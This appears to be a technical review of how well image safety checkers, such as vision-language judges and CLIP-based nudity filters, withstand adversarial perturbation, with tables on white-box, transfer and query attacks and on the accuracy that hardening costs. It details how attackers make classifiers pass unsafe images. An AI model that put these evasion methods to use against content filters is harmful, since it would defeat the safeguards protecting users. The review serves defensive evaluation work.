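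Judges that answer in text are harder to test because they generate replies word by word, and the gradient does not pass through the selection of each word. The tester therefore needs a substitute objective, usually the probability of a fixed target reply. If the target is "unsafe" but the model normally begins with "The image shows", the attack may mostly work to change the opening words. It can then fail on an image whose verdict would have been easy to change.

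### PerspectiveVision's attack did not break the undefended model

Qu and colleagues took some sensible precautions. Their attack on vision-language models targeted the opposite verdict, which avoids the vanishing gradient in the example above. They used three gradient-based attacks, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification), and ran PGD and DeepFool for up to 100 steps. They also measured the effect of random noise. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that stayed correct.

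| Checker and images | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter, real | 100.0 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.3 |
| LLaVA, real | 94.5 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA, generated | 95.9 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 46.9 | 66.6 |
| PerspectiveVision, *UnsafeBench* test set | 98.6 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| PerspectiveVision, outside generated set | 96.6 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 91.2 |

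The second row is the main reason to doubt the fourth. The PGD attack in the table left undefended LLaVA with 71.2 percent of its correct answers, so it was probably too weak to measure how much fine-tuning had added. An attack's failure against a defended model means little unless the same attack can break an undefended one. Schlarmann and colleagues designed their attack to break the original models completely before using it on hardened ones.

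The other columns support the same conclusion. The Stable Diffusion filter lost 60 points when up to 100 steps of PGD replaced one step of FGSM, but LLaVA lost only 7 and PerspectiveVision 3. DeepFool also did much better than PGD against LLaVA, with the same budget and step limit. PGD should have been able to find any perturbation that DeepFool found, so its result was evidently far from the worst case.

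The average includes random noise as one of its four attacks, which helps the Stable Diffusion filter reach 41.3 percent despite scoring zero under PGD. A better measure would count an image only if all four attacks failed on it. If all the attacks used the same images, the published totals put PerspectiveVision's score on that measure between 80.8 and 92.6 percent for the *UnsafeBench* images and between 64.8 and 88.4 percent for the outside set. The lower limits apply if no two attacks succeeded on the same image.

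All these scores also leave out images that PerspectiveVision misjudged before the attack. This matters more on the outside set, where its F1 was 0.675. If its clean accuracy there were 75 percent, for example, the PGD figure of 88.6 percent would mean an overall robust accuracy of about 66 percent. The results also combine safe and unsafe images, so they do not show how often an attacker could get an unsafe image past the classifier.

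The paper reports no repeated runs from random starting points, larger budgets, runs beyond 100 steps or gradient-free attacks. It also reports no attack on the small CLIP heads that Qu and colleagues trained on the same images as PerspectiveVision. That comparison would have been informative because, if varied training images produce robustness, those heads should show some of it. If the heads fell to zero like the older CLIP filters, the explanation would have to lie in the language model or the attack.

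Fine-tuning may still have helped. PerspectiveVision did better than LLaVA in every column, as expected if training had moved its answers further from the boundary between safe and unsafe. Fine-tuning also made the replies more uniform, which should have made a fixed target reply easier to reach. But PerspectiveVision's replies name the violated category as well as the verdict, so a target chosen for LLaVA might fit them badly. The numbers are reasonable evidence of resistance to weak attacks, but the 92.6 percent should not be treated as white-box robustness.

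### Fixed test images and partial knowledge

Muneer and Woo report a low attack success rate, but they do not describe recomputing the attack against their finished classifier. If the attack images were computed to mislead an older filter, the test measured how well the attack transfers to a new classifier, which would resist many of the images without any special training because its weights are different. They also do not give the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps.

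Some of their other numbers, the success rates for attacks with one prompt and with four, are hard to interpret. If an attack with four prompts succeeds whenever any of them does, its rate should be at least as high as the rate for one. But for one text attack on their classifier, the rate was 1.13 percent with one prompt and 0.21 percent with four. Either the measure works differently or the table has an error.

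Croce and colleagues checked their attacks much more thoroughly, but mostly on the task of judging which synthetic pictures look alike. The FARE version of ConvNeXt-B fell from 90.6 percent to 74.3 percent accuracy after 50 attack steps at 4/255, and was still at 74.3 percent after 1,000. Square Attack with 5,000 queries produced no further errors. The TeCoA version's accuracy reached zero once the budget was large enough, as it should if the attack works properly.

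These checks make masked gradients an unlikely explanation for FARE's robustness. The attack also reduced undefended CLIP to 0.0 percent on the same task, which confirms that it works against an undefended model. PerspectiveVision's evaluation lacked this check.

The nudity test was weaker because its attack was only grey-box. Over 200 steps, the attack changed each picture to minimise its average distance to 16 example images from the other class. The checker, however, uses only the nearest reference image. A picture can be close to the 16 examples on average without being closest to a safe reference, and it can also get the wrong label by moving close to just one. An attacker with the reference images could optimise for the checker's actual rule.

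No one knows how far FARE's 75.0 percent accuracy on unsafe images would fall in that case. The LAION detector lost all its remaining accuracy once the attacker had its head, but that detector's encoder had no adversarial training. FARE would probably keep some of its advantage, because the similarity tests show that its embeddings are harder to move. However, those tests limited image changes to 4/255, and the nudity test allowed changes twice as large. The 75.0 percent is therefore an upper limit on FARE's accuracy against a white-box attacker.

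The object-recognition results for hardened encoders need similar care. The SAFT encoder lost only a few points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, which suggests that its robustness is mostly real. But a standard attack does not help much if researchers run it on different weights or with different settings. The AutoAttack results for TGA-ZSR conflict and need a direct replication.

### White-box tests of other fine-tuned judges

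Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is a useful comparison because its developers published a white-box test of their own model (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024). They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model to classify either a user's prompt of text and an image or a chatbot's written response to that prompt. As in PerspectiveVision's training, they shuffled the list of unsafe categories and randomly left out some that did not apply.

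The attack used PGD to change the images in 100 harmful conversations so that the judge would call them safe. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts and responses that the judge called safe.

| Perturbation budget | Harmful prompts passed | Harmful responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 | 6 |
| 8/255 | 70 | 22 |
| 128/255 | 82 | 27 |
| 255/255 | 82 | 27 |

At 8/255, the judge caught 30 percent of harmful prompts, down from 79 percent. By the measure used for PerspectiveVision, the judge kept about 38 percent of its correct answers on harmful prompts. With only 100 conversations, the 70 percent miss rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the fall is far too large to be chance. Chi and colleagues recommend adversarial training to improve robustness.

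The problem may be worse than these results show, because a better-tuned attack might have got more prompts through. The attack took at most 100 steps, each of size 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, a single step was more than three times the 8/255 budget. Every update would then have pushed the affected pixel values to their upper or lower limit, leaving no room for finer adjustments.

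At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole picture, yet the judge still caught 18 percent of the harmful prompts. The attack left the text unchanged, and some prompts were probably harmful because of their text. For a checker that reads only images, the same result would be a clear sign that the attack had failed. The unchanged text also explains why responses were harder to get past the judge, which could classify the written response without relying much on the image.

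Llama Guard 3 Vision is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a classifier of generated images, and Chi and colleagues say it is not meant for classifying images alone. The attack budget was also about three times the one used for PerspectiveVision. Even so, the result shows that ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands of safety examples does not by itself make a vision-language judge robust to white-box attacks.

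A brief search for newer white-box tests of fine-tuned judges found one. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used attacks at 8/255 to make four such judges classify between 70 and 81 percent of safe images as unsafe. This is the opposite error to letting unsafe images through, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety fine-tuning protects the image input.

The base model may also matter. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD on general questions about images and found that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA-1.5-13B, though it started from a lower score. Llama Guard 3 Vision comes from the Llama 3.2 Vision family and PerspectiveVision from LLaVA. This evidence suggests that PerspectiveVision was built on the more fragile family, which makes its high score more surprising.

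### The experiment that would settle it

The dispute is about a public base model and an open-source judge, so other researchers could resolve it fairly easily. They would need to compare five systems on the same generated images:

- LLaVA-1.5-7B without fine-tuning
- PerspectiveVision
- PerspectiveVision retrained on only the real images in *UnsafeBench*
- PerspectiveVision with a FARE encoder
- a small head on an ordinary CLIP encoder, trained on the same images as PerspectiveVision

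The head provides a check on the attack, because earlier results suggest the attack should reduce the head's accuracy to almost zero. The researchers would then strengthen the attack until undefended LLaVA's accuracy also fell close to zero, and only then use it on the other models. The attack's loss should compare the probabilities of the two verdicts in the format each model uses. The attack should run at single precision, from several starting points, and for both 100 and 1,000 steps. A gradient-free attack would also help detect gradient masking.

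The budgets should include 0.01, to match the original test, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, to match the work on hardened encoders. One much larger budget would show whether accuracy eventually reaches zero. The results should cover every test image, including those the checker misclassified even without an attack. They should give separate figures for unsafe images passed and safe images blocked. An image should count as correctly classified only if the checker classifies it correctly under every attack.

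With 500 unsafe images, a robust accuracy of 90 percent would have a margin of error of less than 3 points, which is small enough to detect differences of this size. Running a thousand steps on each image would require half a million forward and backward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model. That would take roughly a day or two on one A100 GPU for each system and budget, not counting restarts.

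If PerspectiveVision fell to nearly the same level as undefended LLaVA, the reported gain would have come from a weak attack. If it stayed above 80 percent at 0.01 while LLaVA was near zero, the gain would be real, and adversarial-training researchers would have to explain how ordinary fine-tuning produced it. The version trained only on real images would then show whether the gain came from the generated images, as Qu and colleagues believe, or whether any safety fine-tuning would have produced it. An intermediate result is quite possible, and it could be compared with the FARE version, which would show what adversarial training achieves on the same images.

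A natural extension is to train the encoder adversarially inside the complete judge. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders hardened beforehand with one trained adversarially as part of the whole model, but it does so for LLaVA on captions and general questions. On present evidence, PerspectiveVision would most likely lose most of its 92.6 percent in the experiment, while the FARE version would keep a substantial part of its accuracy.

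## Does the robustness carry over to attacks not seen in training?

Min-max training prepares a checker for changes of at most ε to each pixel value, computed on the checker itself. An attacker may instead compute the changes on another model, distribute them differently across the picture, or change the picture's style or content. Robustness carries over to some of these attacks much better than to others.

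Transfer attacks, which are computed on another model, should cause the least trouble, because at the same perturbation budget they can do no more damage than the worst-case perturbations that min-max training already searches for. They still matter because most checkers are not hardened, and because some defences train only on perturbations from other models and so don't protect against a white-box attacker.

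### Checkers that share an encoder

Suppose two checkers use the same public CLIP encoder φ but have different private heads, which give the scores w₁·φ(x) and w₂·φ(x). A perturbation then moves the image's embedding by the same amount for both. If w₁ and w₂ have equal length and the angle between them is θ, moving the embedding in the direction that lowers the first score fastest lowers the second score by cos θ times as much. Heads trained to recognise nudity probably point in similar directions. If cos θ is 0.6, the second score falls 60 percent as much as the first, which may well be enough to evade the second checker, since a small perturbation can move an ordinary CLIP embedding a long way. The LAION detector lost most of its accuracy in this way to an attacker who had its encoder but not its head.

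*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) measured how well attacks transfer between four detectors that classify images as real or generated. This task differs from safety checking, but some of the designs are the same. UnivFD is a single linear layer on a frozen CLIP encoder, and DRCT-CLIP also uses CLIP. DRCT-ConvB and Corvi use convolutional networks. All four were trained on the same set of real and Stable Diffusion images.

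The test set had 1,500 images, half of them generated. The researchers perturbed both halves by up to 8/255 to reverse the detectors' verdicts, so an AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank real images as more suspicious than generated ones. The table shows each detector's AUC under PGD attacks computed on the other detectors.

| Detector under attack | No attack | Computed on UnivFD | Computed on DRCT-CLIP | Computed on DRCT-ConvB | Computed on Corvi |
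|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.914 | – | 0.180 | 0.805 | 0.775 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 0.877 | 0.075 | – | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.164 | – | 0.007 |
| Corvi | 0.854 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.764 | – |

The two CLIP detectors were very vulnerable to attacks computed on each other, but much less so to attacks from the convolutional detectors. All four detectors shared the same training data, so that can't explain the difference. But attacks can also transfer without a shared encoder, since DRCT-ConvB did worst of all under the attack from Corvi.

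Some attacks rarely transfer to an encoder with different weights. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) tested images crafted to make an encoder mistake them for a chosen, unrelated target. They succeeded 93.9 percent of the time on the CLIP encoder they were made for, but only 1.1 percent on another CLIP encoder of a slightly different design. An attack counted as a success only if the chosen target was the best match. Reversing a safe-or-unsafe verdict is easier, so a checker with a different CLIP encoder may be less well protected than these numbers suggest.

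### Hardened encoders have weaknesses in common

Switching to a hardened encoder protects a checker from most attacks computed on ordinary CLIP, but may expose it to attacks computed on other hardened encoders. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with four image encoders: ordinary CLIP, FARE, TeCoA and a related method, SimCLIP. They used 500 image questions that every version had answered correctly, and perturbed the images by up to 4/255.

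Perturbations computed with ordinary CLIP changed none of the FARE version's answers, while those computed with TeCoA changed 6.4 percent and those with SimCLIP changed 11.8 percent. Attacking the FARE version directly changed 13.8 percent, so using SimCLIP as a substitute was only slightly less effective.

These percentages are low partly because the attack was weak. It changed only 35.0 percent of undefended LLaVA's answers, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues reduced that model's score to zero on a similar test at the same budget. The comparison between encoders is therefore more informative than the percentages.

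Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each model was sensitive to. In ordinary models these were scattered and differed from model to model, while in hardened models they were in similar places, mostly around the subject of the picture. This fits the earlier example of a linear checker that switches from faint texture to shape, since models can pick up many different faint textures but use the same shapes.

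An operator who hardens an encoder privately should not count on its secrecy, because an attacker could develop an attack on a public encoder hardened in a similar way and then use it against the private one. The private encoder would still have whatever robustness it shows in a white-box test.

Purification defences, which clean up an image before it is classified, did much worse. Wang and colleagues tested eight of them against perturbations of up to 4/255. An attack that ignored purification caused errors on 5 to 33 percent of images, but an attack computed with a ninth purifier caused errors on 58 to 96 percent.

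### Compression and robust CLIP features

Websites usually shrink and compress the pictures people upload, which might destroy an adversarial perturbation. Mavali and colleagues simulated this by reducing each image to 75 percent of its size and saving it as a JPEG at quality 50. This undid much of the damage from simple transfer attacks. For example, UnivFD's AUC under the attack transferred from DRCT-CLIP rose from 0.180 to 0.615.

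Compression is not a reliable defence. It did little against the strongest attack tested, which was computed for each detector on the other three together. After compression, the four detectors' average AUC under this attack was only 0.015. Much heavier processing raised it to 0.282, but also lowered the average AUC on untampered images from 0.875 to 0.666.

The strongest attack also affected HIVE, a commercial detector whose internals the researchers did not have access to. On 200 images, HIVE's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.868 at a perturbation size of 4/255 and to 0.766 at 8/255. At 8/255, the share of generated images it caught fell from 99 to 30 percent, with the false-positive rate held at 5 percent. The company confirmed the result.

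The researchers then replaced UnivFD's encoder with FARE encoders trained at 2/255 and 4/255, and retrained only the linear layer on the original images. The table shows the AUC under the same strongest attack at 8/255.

| Encoder in UnivFD | No attack | No attack, compressed | Attacked | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.858 | 0.605 | 0.757 |
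| FARE, 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.722 | 0.772 |

The values for the two FARE versions under attack are higher in the paper's text (0.689 and 0.757) than in its table, but the improvement is very large either way. It looks smaller at a fixed threshold with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. There, the 4/255 version caught 54.4 percent of generated images without an attack and 29.7 percent under attack. Ordinary CLIP caught 65.9 percent without an attack and none under attack.

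These figures are probably upper limits. Mavali and colleagues ran the same attacks as before and do not describe computing any on a hardened encoder. An attacker who suspected that the detector used FARE could compute the attack on a public hardened encoder instead, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this would work considerably better.

Detectors of generated images are also an imperfect analogy for safety checkers. They may rely on faint traces left by the generator, and adversarial training suppresses such patterns. Nudity is visible to anyone, so a safety checker should lose less without them.

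When a classifier is trained to detect generated images, the noise itself can also count as evidence. On one of the two HIVE test sets, doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy on generated images from 72.0 to 82.0 percent and lowered it on real ones from 82.0 to 69.4 percent, perhaps because the added noise looked synthetic. There is no obvious reason for noise to affect a nudity classifier in this way.

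Even so, this experiment provides some of the missing evidence on unsafe images. It shows that a FARE encoder trained on photographs remained useful under attack on a test set that included images from Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o.

### Training on perturbations from several models

If transfer attacks are the main threat, a developer can train against them directly. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who can download public models but can't see the target's weights, train a substitute or send the target many queries. They compute perturbations on a few public models in advance, then train the target to classify the perturbed images correctly. They hope that perturbations from different models are similar enough for a few models to represent the rest.

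The test covered object recognition, using 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, which gives 264 possible attacks. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, and its last column gives the result for the most damaging attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Min-max adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

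For ImageNet, PubDef used one attack algorithm and only three source models, one ordinary, one adversarially trained and one trained to tolerate corrupted images. Its accuracy was 70.6 percent against the attacks it had trained on and 63.0 percent against the worst of the others, so most of the robustness carried over. The variety of the sources mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, leaving out the corruption-trained source lowered robust accuracy by 31.7 points, while going from four sources to 24 raised it by only about one point.

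PubDef's accuracy fell to zero against a white-box attack. Other training on perturbations computed in advance has the same weakness. The method would also work poorly for a checker with a frozen public encoder, because the attacker would already have most of the model. An operator would have to retrain the encoder as well and keep the new weights secret.

### Attacks that use only the checker's answers

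A model can resist transfer attacks and still be easy to attack through repeated queries. Sitawarin and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 models under a version of Square Attack that used the models' scores as well as their final labels.

| Training | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Min-max adversarial training | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |

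PubDef helped a little against attacks with 100 queries and hardly at all against those with 1,000. Min-max training did far better, as expected of a method that prepares a model for white-box attacks. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8 percent, slightly above the 78.9 percent for the min-max model with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy to 88.9 percent. Because randomness can hide weaknesses without removing them, the noise defence would also need to be tested against attacks designed to overcome it.

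The best evidence for hardened CLIP encoders is still the failure of Square Attack in Croce and colleagues' image-similarity test. Mavali and colleagues found their own query attack weak even against ordinary detectors, reducing the average AUC only from 0.875 to 0.738, but they attribute this partly to their limit of 500 queries. In *Mirage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker with limited black-box access could still evade widely used output checkers, though none of these checkers were hardened.

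### A different measure of pixel change

The maximum norm limits the largest single change. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Croce and colleagues trained their encoders only on maximum-norm perturbations, which change each pixel value by at most 4/255, then also tested them on Euclidean perturbations with a length of up to 3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a length of 3 changes each of the 150,528 values by about 2/255, which is within the training limit. But the same length can also turn three black pixels white, since that changes nine colour values by 1 each and √9 is 3. The training limit rules out changes that large, so some of the Euclidean perturbations were of a kind the encoders had not been trained on.

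The task was again to match human judgements of which pictures look alike. NIGHTS, the source of the earlier similarity results, uses synthetic pictures that differ in attributes such as pose, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS uses small patches of real images with various distortions. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched human judgements. LipSim, included for comparison, is a similarity measure designed to resist Euclidean perturbations.

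| Model | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, maximum norm | NIGHTS, Euclidean | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, maximum norm | BAPPS, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE, ConvNeXt-B | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| TeCoA, ConvNeXt-B | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| FARE, DINO | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

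On NIGHTS, most of the robustness carried over. Although it wasn't trained against Euclidean attacks, the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B scored 66.1 percent under them, compared with LipSim's 53.1 percent. The FARE model's score fell only to 65.6 percent when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. The drop from 74.3 to 66.1 percent doesn't measure how much robustness was lost, because there is no reason to think that a perturbation of 4/255 in one norm is as hard to withstand as a perturbation of 3 in the other.

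On BAPPS, however, the same encoder scored only 6.0 percent under Euclidean attack, below LipSim's 12.3 percent. It also did badly under the kind of attack it had trained on, so the main problem was probably the task. When pictures differ only in fine distortions, as they do in BAPPS, a small perturbation can easily change which two look more alike. Recognising nudity is closer to the NIGHTS task, which depends on visible content. But all the published attacks in Croce and colleagues' nudity tests used the maximum norm, so no one has measured how FARE's 75.0 percent on attacked unsafe images would change under a Euclidean attack.

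Broader tests on object recognition give reason for caution. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) introduced a benchmark of attacks not used in training, and found that training on maximum-norm attacks generalised poorly to them. Training on Euclidean-norm attacks did better, and combining the two added little. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained on maximum-norm attacks and tested on two other norms to find which network designs help robustness carry over. An operator choosing a hardened encoder could run the same kind of test on unsafe images.

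### Changes of style and content

A brief search found no study that tests a min-max-trained unsafe-image checker on stylised pictures, or that compares hardened and ordinary checkers on the oil paintings and grids that were hard to classify in *UnsafeBench*. Muneer and Woo used generated images but did not test the effect of style separately.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that little would carry over. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on repainted objects by only five points. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on natural changes in meaning and appearance, in classification, segmentation and answering questions about images. Robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Hardening a checker against small pixel changes may therefore make it slightly worse at handling the variation that users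 of a hosted generator can produce.

A developer can train for both kinds of change at once. In *Towards Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2023), Zou trained a small network, ResNet-18, to separate real photographs from Stable Diffusion images. One version trained on pixel perturbations computed with a fast single-step method. Another trained on rotated and shifted images, using the most damaging of ten random alterations of each picture. A third used both methods. The table shows accuracy against a white-box attack at about 8/255 and against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts.

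| Training | Clean | Pixel perturbation | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 4.1 | 31.1 |
| Rotations and shifts only | 86.0 | 5.9 | 85.5 |
| Perturbations only | 82.9 | 58.5 | 25.1 |
| Both | 82.4 | 56.1 | 79.8 |

Neither kind of training gave useful protection against the other attack. The network trained only on perturbations did slightly worse on rotated images than the ordinary network. Training on both preserved most of each benefit, though the resulting network scored 2.4 points lower against perturbations and 5.7 points lower against rotations and shifts than the versions specialised for each.

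Zou also combined the two attacks and reports 55.2 percent for the version trained on both. That figure is doubtful because the version trained only on perturbations scored 41.2 percent under the combined attack but 25.1 percent under rotations and shifts alone. A combined attack should lower the score at least as much as either of its parts, so this one evidently did not find the worst case.

The pictures were only 32 pixels square, and rotations are much simpler than changes of artistic style. A computer can rotate a picture ten ways almost instantly without changing what it shows. Restyling it ten times takes far more computation, and someone has to check that each version still deserves its label. Zou's result supports training a classifier on both perturbed and restyled images, but it doesn't show how many styles the training set would need for the classifier to handle a new one.

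## What hardening costs in accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a hardened checker may block more harmless pictures and miss more unsafe ones even when nobody is attacking it. Zhang and colleagues describe a better balance between robustness and accuracy as a key focus of current research. The loss varies by task, and was one to three points in the best nudity test but more than 15 in some tests of general image classification.

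### Why the two goals can conflict

In the earlier example of a linear checker, min-max training moved the weights from a faint texture to a broad shape. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that such a shift can unavoidably reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. In their artificial task, each item belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature, which indicates the correct class 95 percent of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is barely correlated with the class, but their average identifies it almost perfectly. The attacker can change every feature by a small amount, too little to reverse the strong feature but enough to make the weak ones point to the wrong class.

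Suppose a classifier is right on 99 percent of unaltered items. The strong feature is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the classifier can follow it in at most a fifth of those, or its total error would exceed 1 percent. In the other 95 percent, the strong feature is right, but an attacker can reverse the weak features so that they disagree with it. The classifier can't distinguish these altered items from unaltered items of the other class, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 percent.

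If the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most δp / (1 − p). When p is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 percent with or without an attack. Raising clean accuracy to 96 percent limits robust accuracy to 76 percent, and raising it to 99 percent limits robust accuracy to 19 percent.

The conflict comes from the task itself, so more training data would not help. But the proof assumes that no feature is both highly reliable and hard to change. Nudity detection probably has such features, since people recognise most nudity from shapes that survive small pixel changes. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) argues that the trade-off comes entirely from fragile features and cannot exceed what they contribute to ordinary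 accuracy. If so, hardening should reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly in nudity detection, and more in tasks that depend on fine detail.

Limited model capacity can add to the accuracy loss. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) notes that robust classifiers need more data and larger models. A robust classifier must correctly label each training image and every image within ε of it. That can require a more complicated boundary between the classes than an ordinary classifier needs, and a small network may become robust only by misclassifying some of the harder images.

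Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unperturbed images when they had few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the perturbed images worked as useful augmentation. As they added examples, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss, even when they mixed unperturbed images into the training batches.

### Losses on general image tasks

FARE reduces the conflict between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images by keeping embeddings close to those of the original encoder, but cannot eliminate it. The original embeddings depend partly on fragile features that the new encoder can't recover from a perturbed image, so the result of training is a compromise.

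A table in the appendix to Croce and colleagues' paper shows how much accuracy the encoders lost on general image classification, giving their clean accuracy on ImageNet and their average over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder design | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet, FARE | Other datasets, CLIP | Other datasets, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.1 | 55.4 | 70.4 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 71.7 | 56.6 |
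| ConvNeXt-B | 71.8 | 62.6 | 71.6 | 60.2 |

FARE lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 9 to 11 points on ImageNet and 11 to 17 on the other datasets, where TeCoA lowered it further. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 on those other datasets rose from zero to between 21 and 28 percent. The three networks have similar numbers of parameters, so ConvNeXt-B's smaller drop on the other datasets probably reflects its design more than its size.

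These losses are much larger than those in the nudity test, probably because the distinctions are finer. A small shift in an embedding can change which of many similar classes is closest, but it rarely makes a classifier mistake pornography for a landscape. Finding photographs of the same landmark also requires fine distinctions. FARE lowered ConvNeXt-B's mean average precision on this task from 74.6 to 64.1 for Paris landmarks and from 44.7 to 42.2 for Oxford landmarks.

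On some tasks, hardening caused no clear loss of accuracy. It raised clean accuracy in the image-similarity test. Croce and colleagues also tested a filter for pictures of guns, where FARE raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on harmless pictures from 83.6 to 85.8 percent and lowered its accuracy on gun pictures from 99.1 to 98.0 percent. The test pictures came from ImageNet, which was also used for hardening, and this probably made the result look better. Even so, FARE lowered DINO's accuracy on the harmless pictures from 79.9 to 70.9 percent.

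Hardening can severely reduce accuracy on images unlike the training set. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, for encoders hardened on small ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Ordinary CLIP scored 42.6 percent, compared with 21.1 percent after hardening with FARE and 16.4 percent with TeCoA. Diffusion outputs in unusual styles differ less from the training images than satellite images do, but an operator should still measure clean accuracy on them before replacing an encoder.

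The mix of training images may also affect the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues tried their contrastive loss on ImageNet alone, and it improved neither. Their gains therefore seem to depend on varied web images and captions as well as on the loss.

Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE encoders with two perturbation budgets and used each in LLaVA. The table gives the average score on four captioning and question-answering tests.

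| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training to 4/255 lowered scores on clean images by about six points and raised them by about six under the stronger attack. The smaller budget seems to suit a checker that attackers rarely target. But only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully withstood attacks designed to make the model write a chosen text. Those attacks resemble an attempt to make a judge answer "safe".

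Defences applied at inference have a similar setting. The defence in *Diversifying Counterattacks* adds a correcting perturbation to the image, with a threshold that controls how strongly it intervenes. At thresholds up to 0.15, clean accuracy was higher but resistance to attacks was weaker. The paper reports the best balance at 0.17, and higher values could reduce clean accuracy. On the satellite images, the defence's accuracy was 53.5 percent without an attack and 20.2 percent under one, both higher than FARE's, though the attack ran for only ten steps.

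### Errors in 100,000 outputs

The fairest available estimate of the accuracy lost to hardening comes from Croce and colleagues' two-class nudity test, which compares ordinary CLIP with its hardened version, FARE. Both checkers use ConvNeXt-B, the same labelled reference images and the same decision rule, so they differ only in the hardening. Ordinary CLIP correctly classified 95.4 percent of safe images and 99.4 percent of unsafe ones, compared with 92.2 and 98.4 percent for FARE. At these rates, if a service generated 100,000 images and 1 percent were unsafe, switching from ordinary CLIP to FARE would raise the number of safe images wrongly flagged from about 4,600 to about 7,700, and the number of unsafe images missed from 6 to 16.

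| Errors | Ordinary CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Safe images blocked, of 99,000 | 4,554 | 7,722 |
| Unsafe images missed, of 1,000, no attack | 6 | 16 |
| Unsafe images missed, of 1,000, all attacked | 958 | 172 |

Without an attack, FARE blocks 3,168 more harmless images than ordinary CLIP and misses ten more unsafe ones. Of the images FARE blocks, 11 percent are unsafe, compared with 18 percent for CLIP. If attackers perturb every unsafe image at the tested strength of 8/255, FARE misses 786 fewer than CLIP, so it wrongly blocks about four more harmless images for each miss it prevents.

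FARE misses fewer images once attackers perturb more than about 13 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. If they perturb 100, FARE prevents about 70 misses but wrongly blocks about 45 extra pictures for each miss it prevents. On a hosted generator, the number of perturbed images may stay below 13 because users can't set pixel values.

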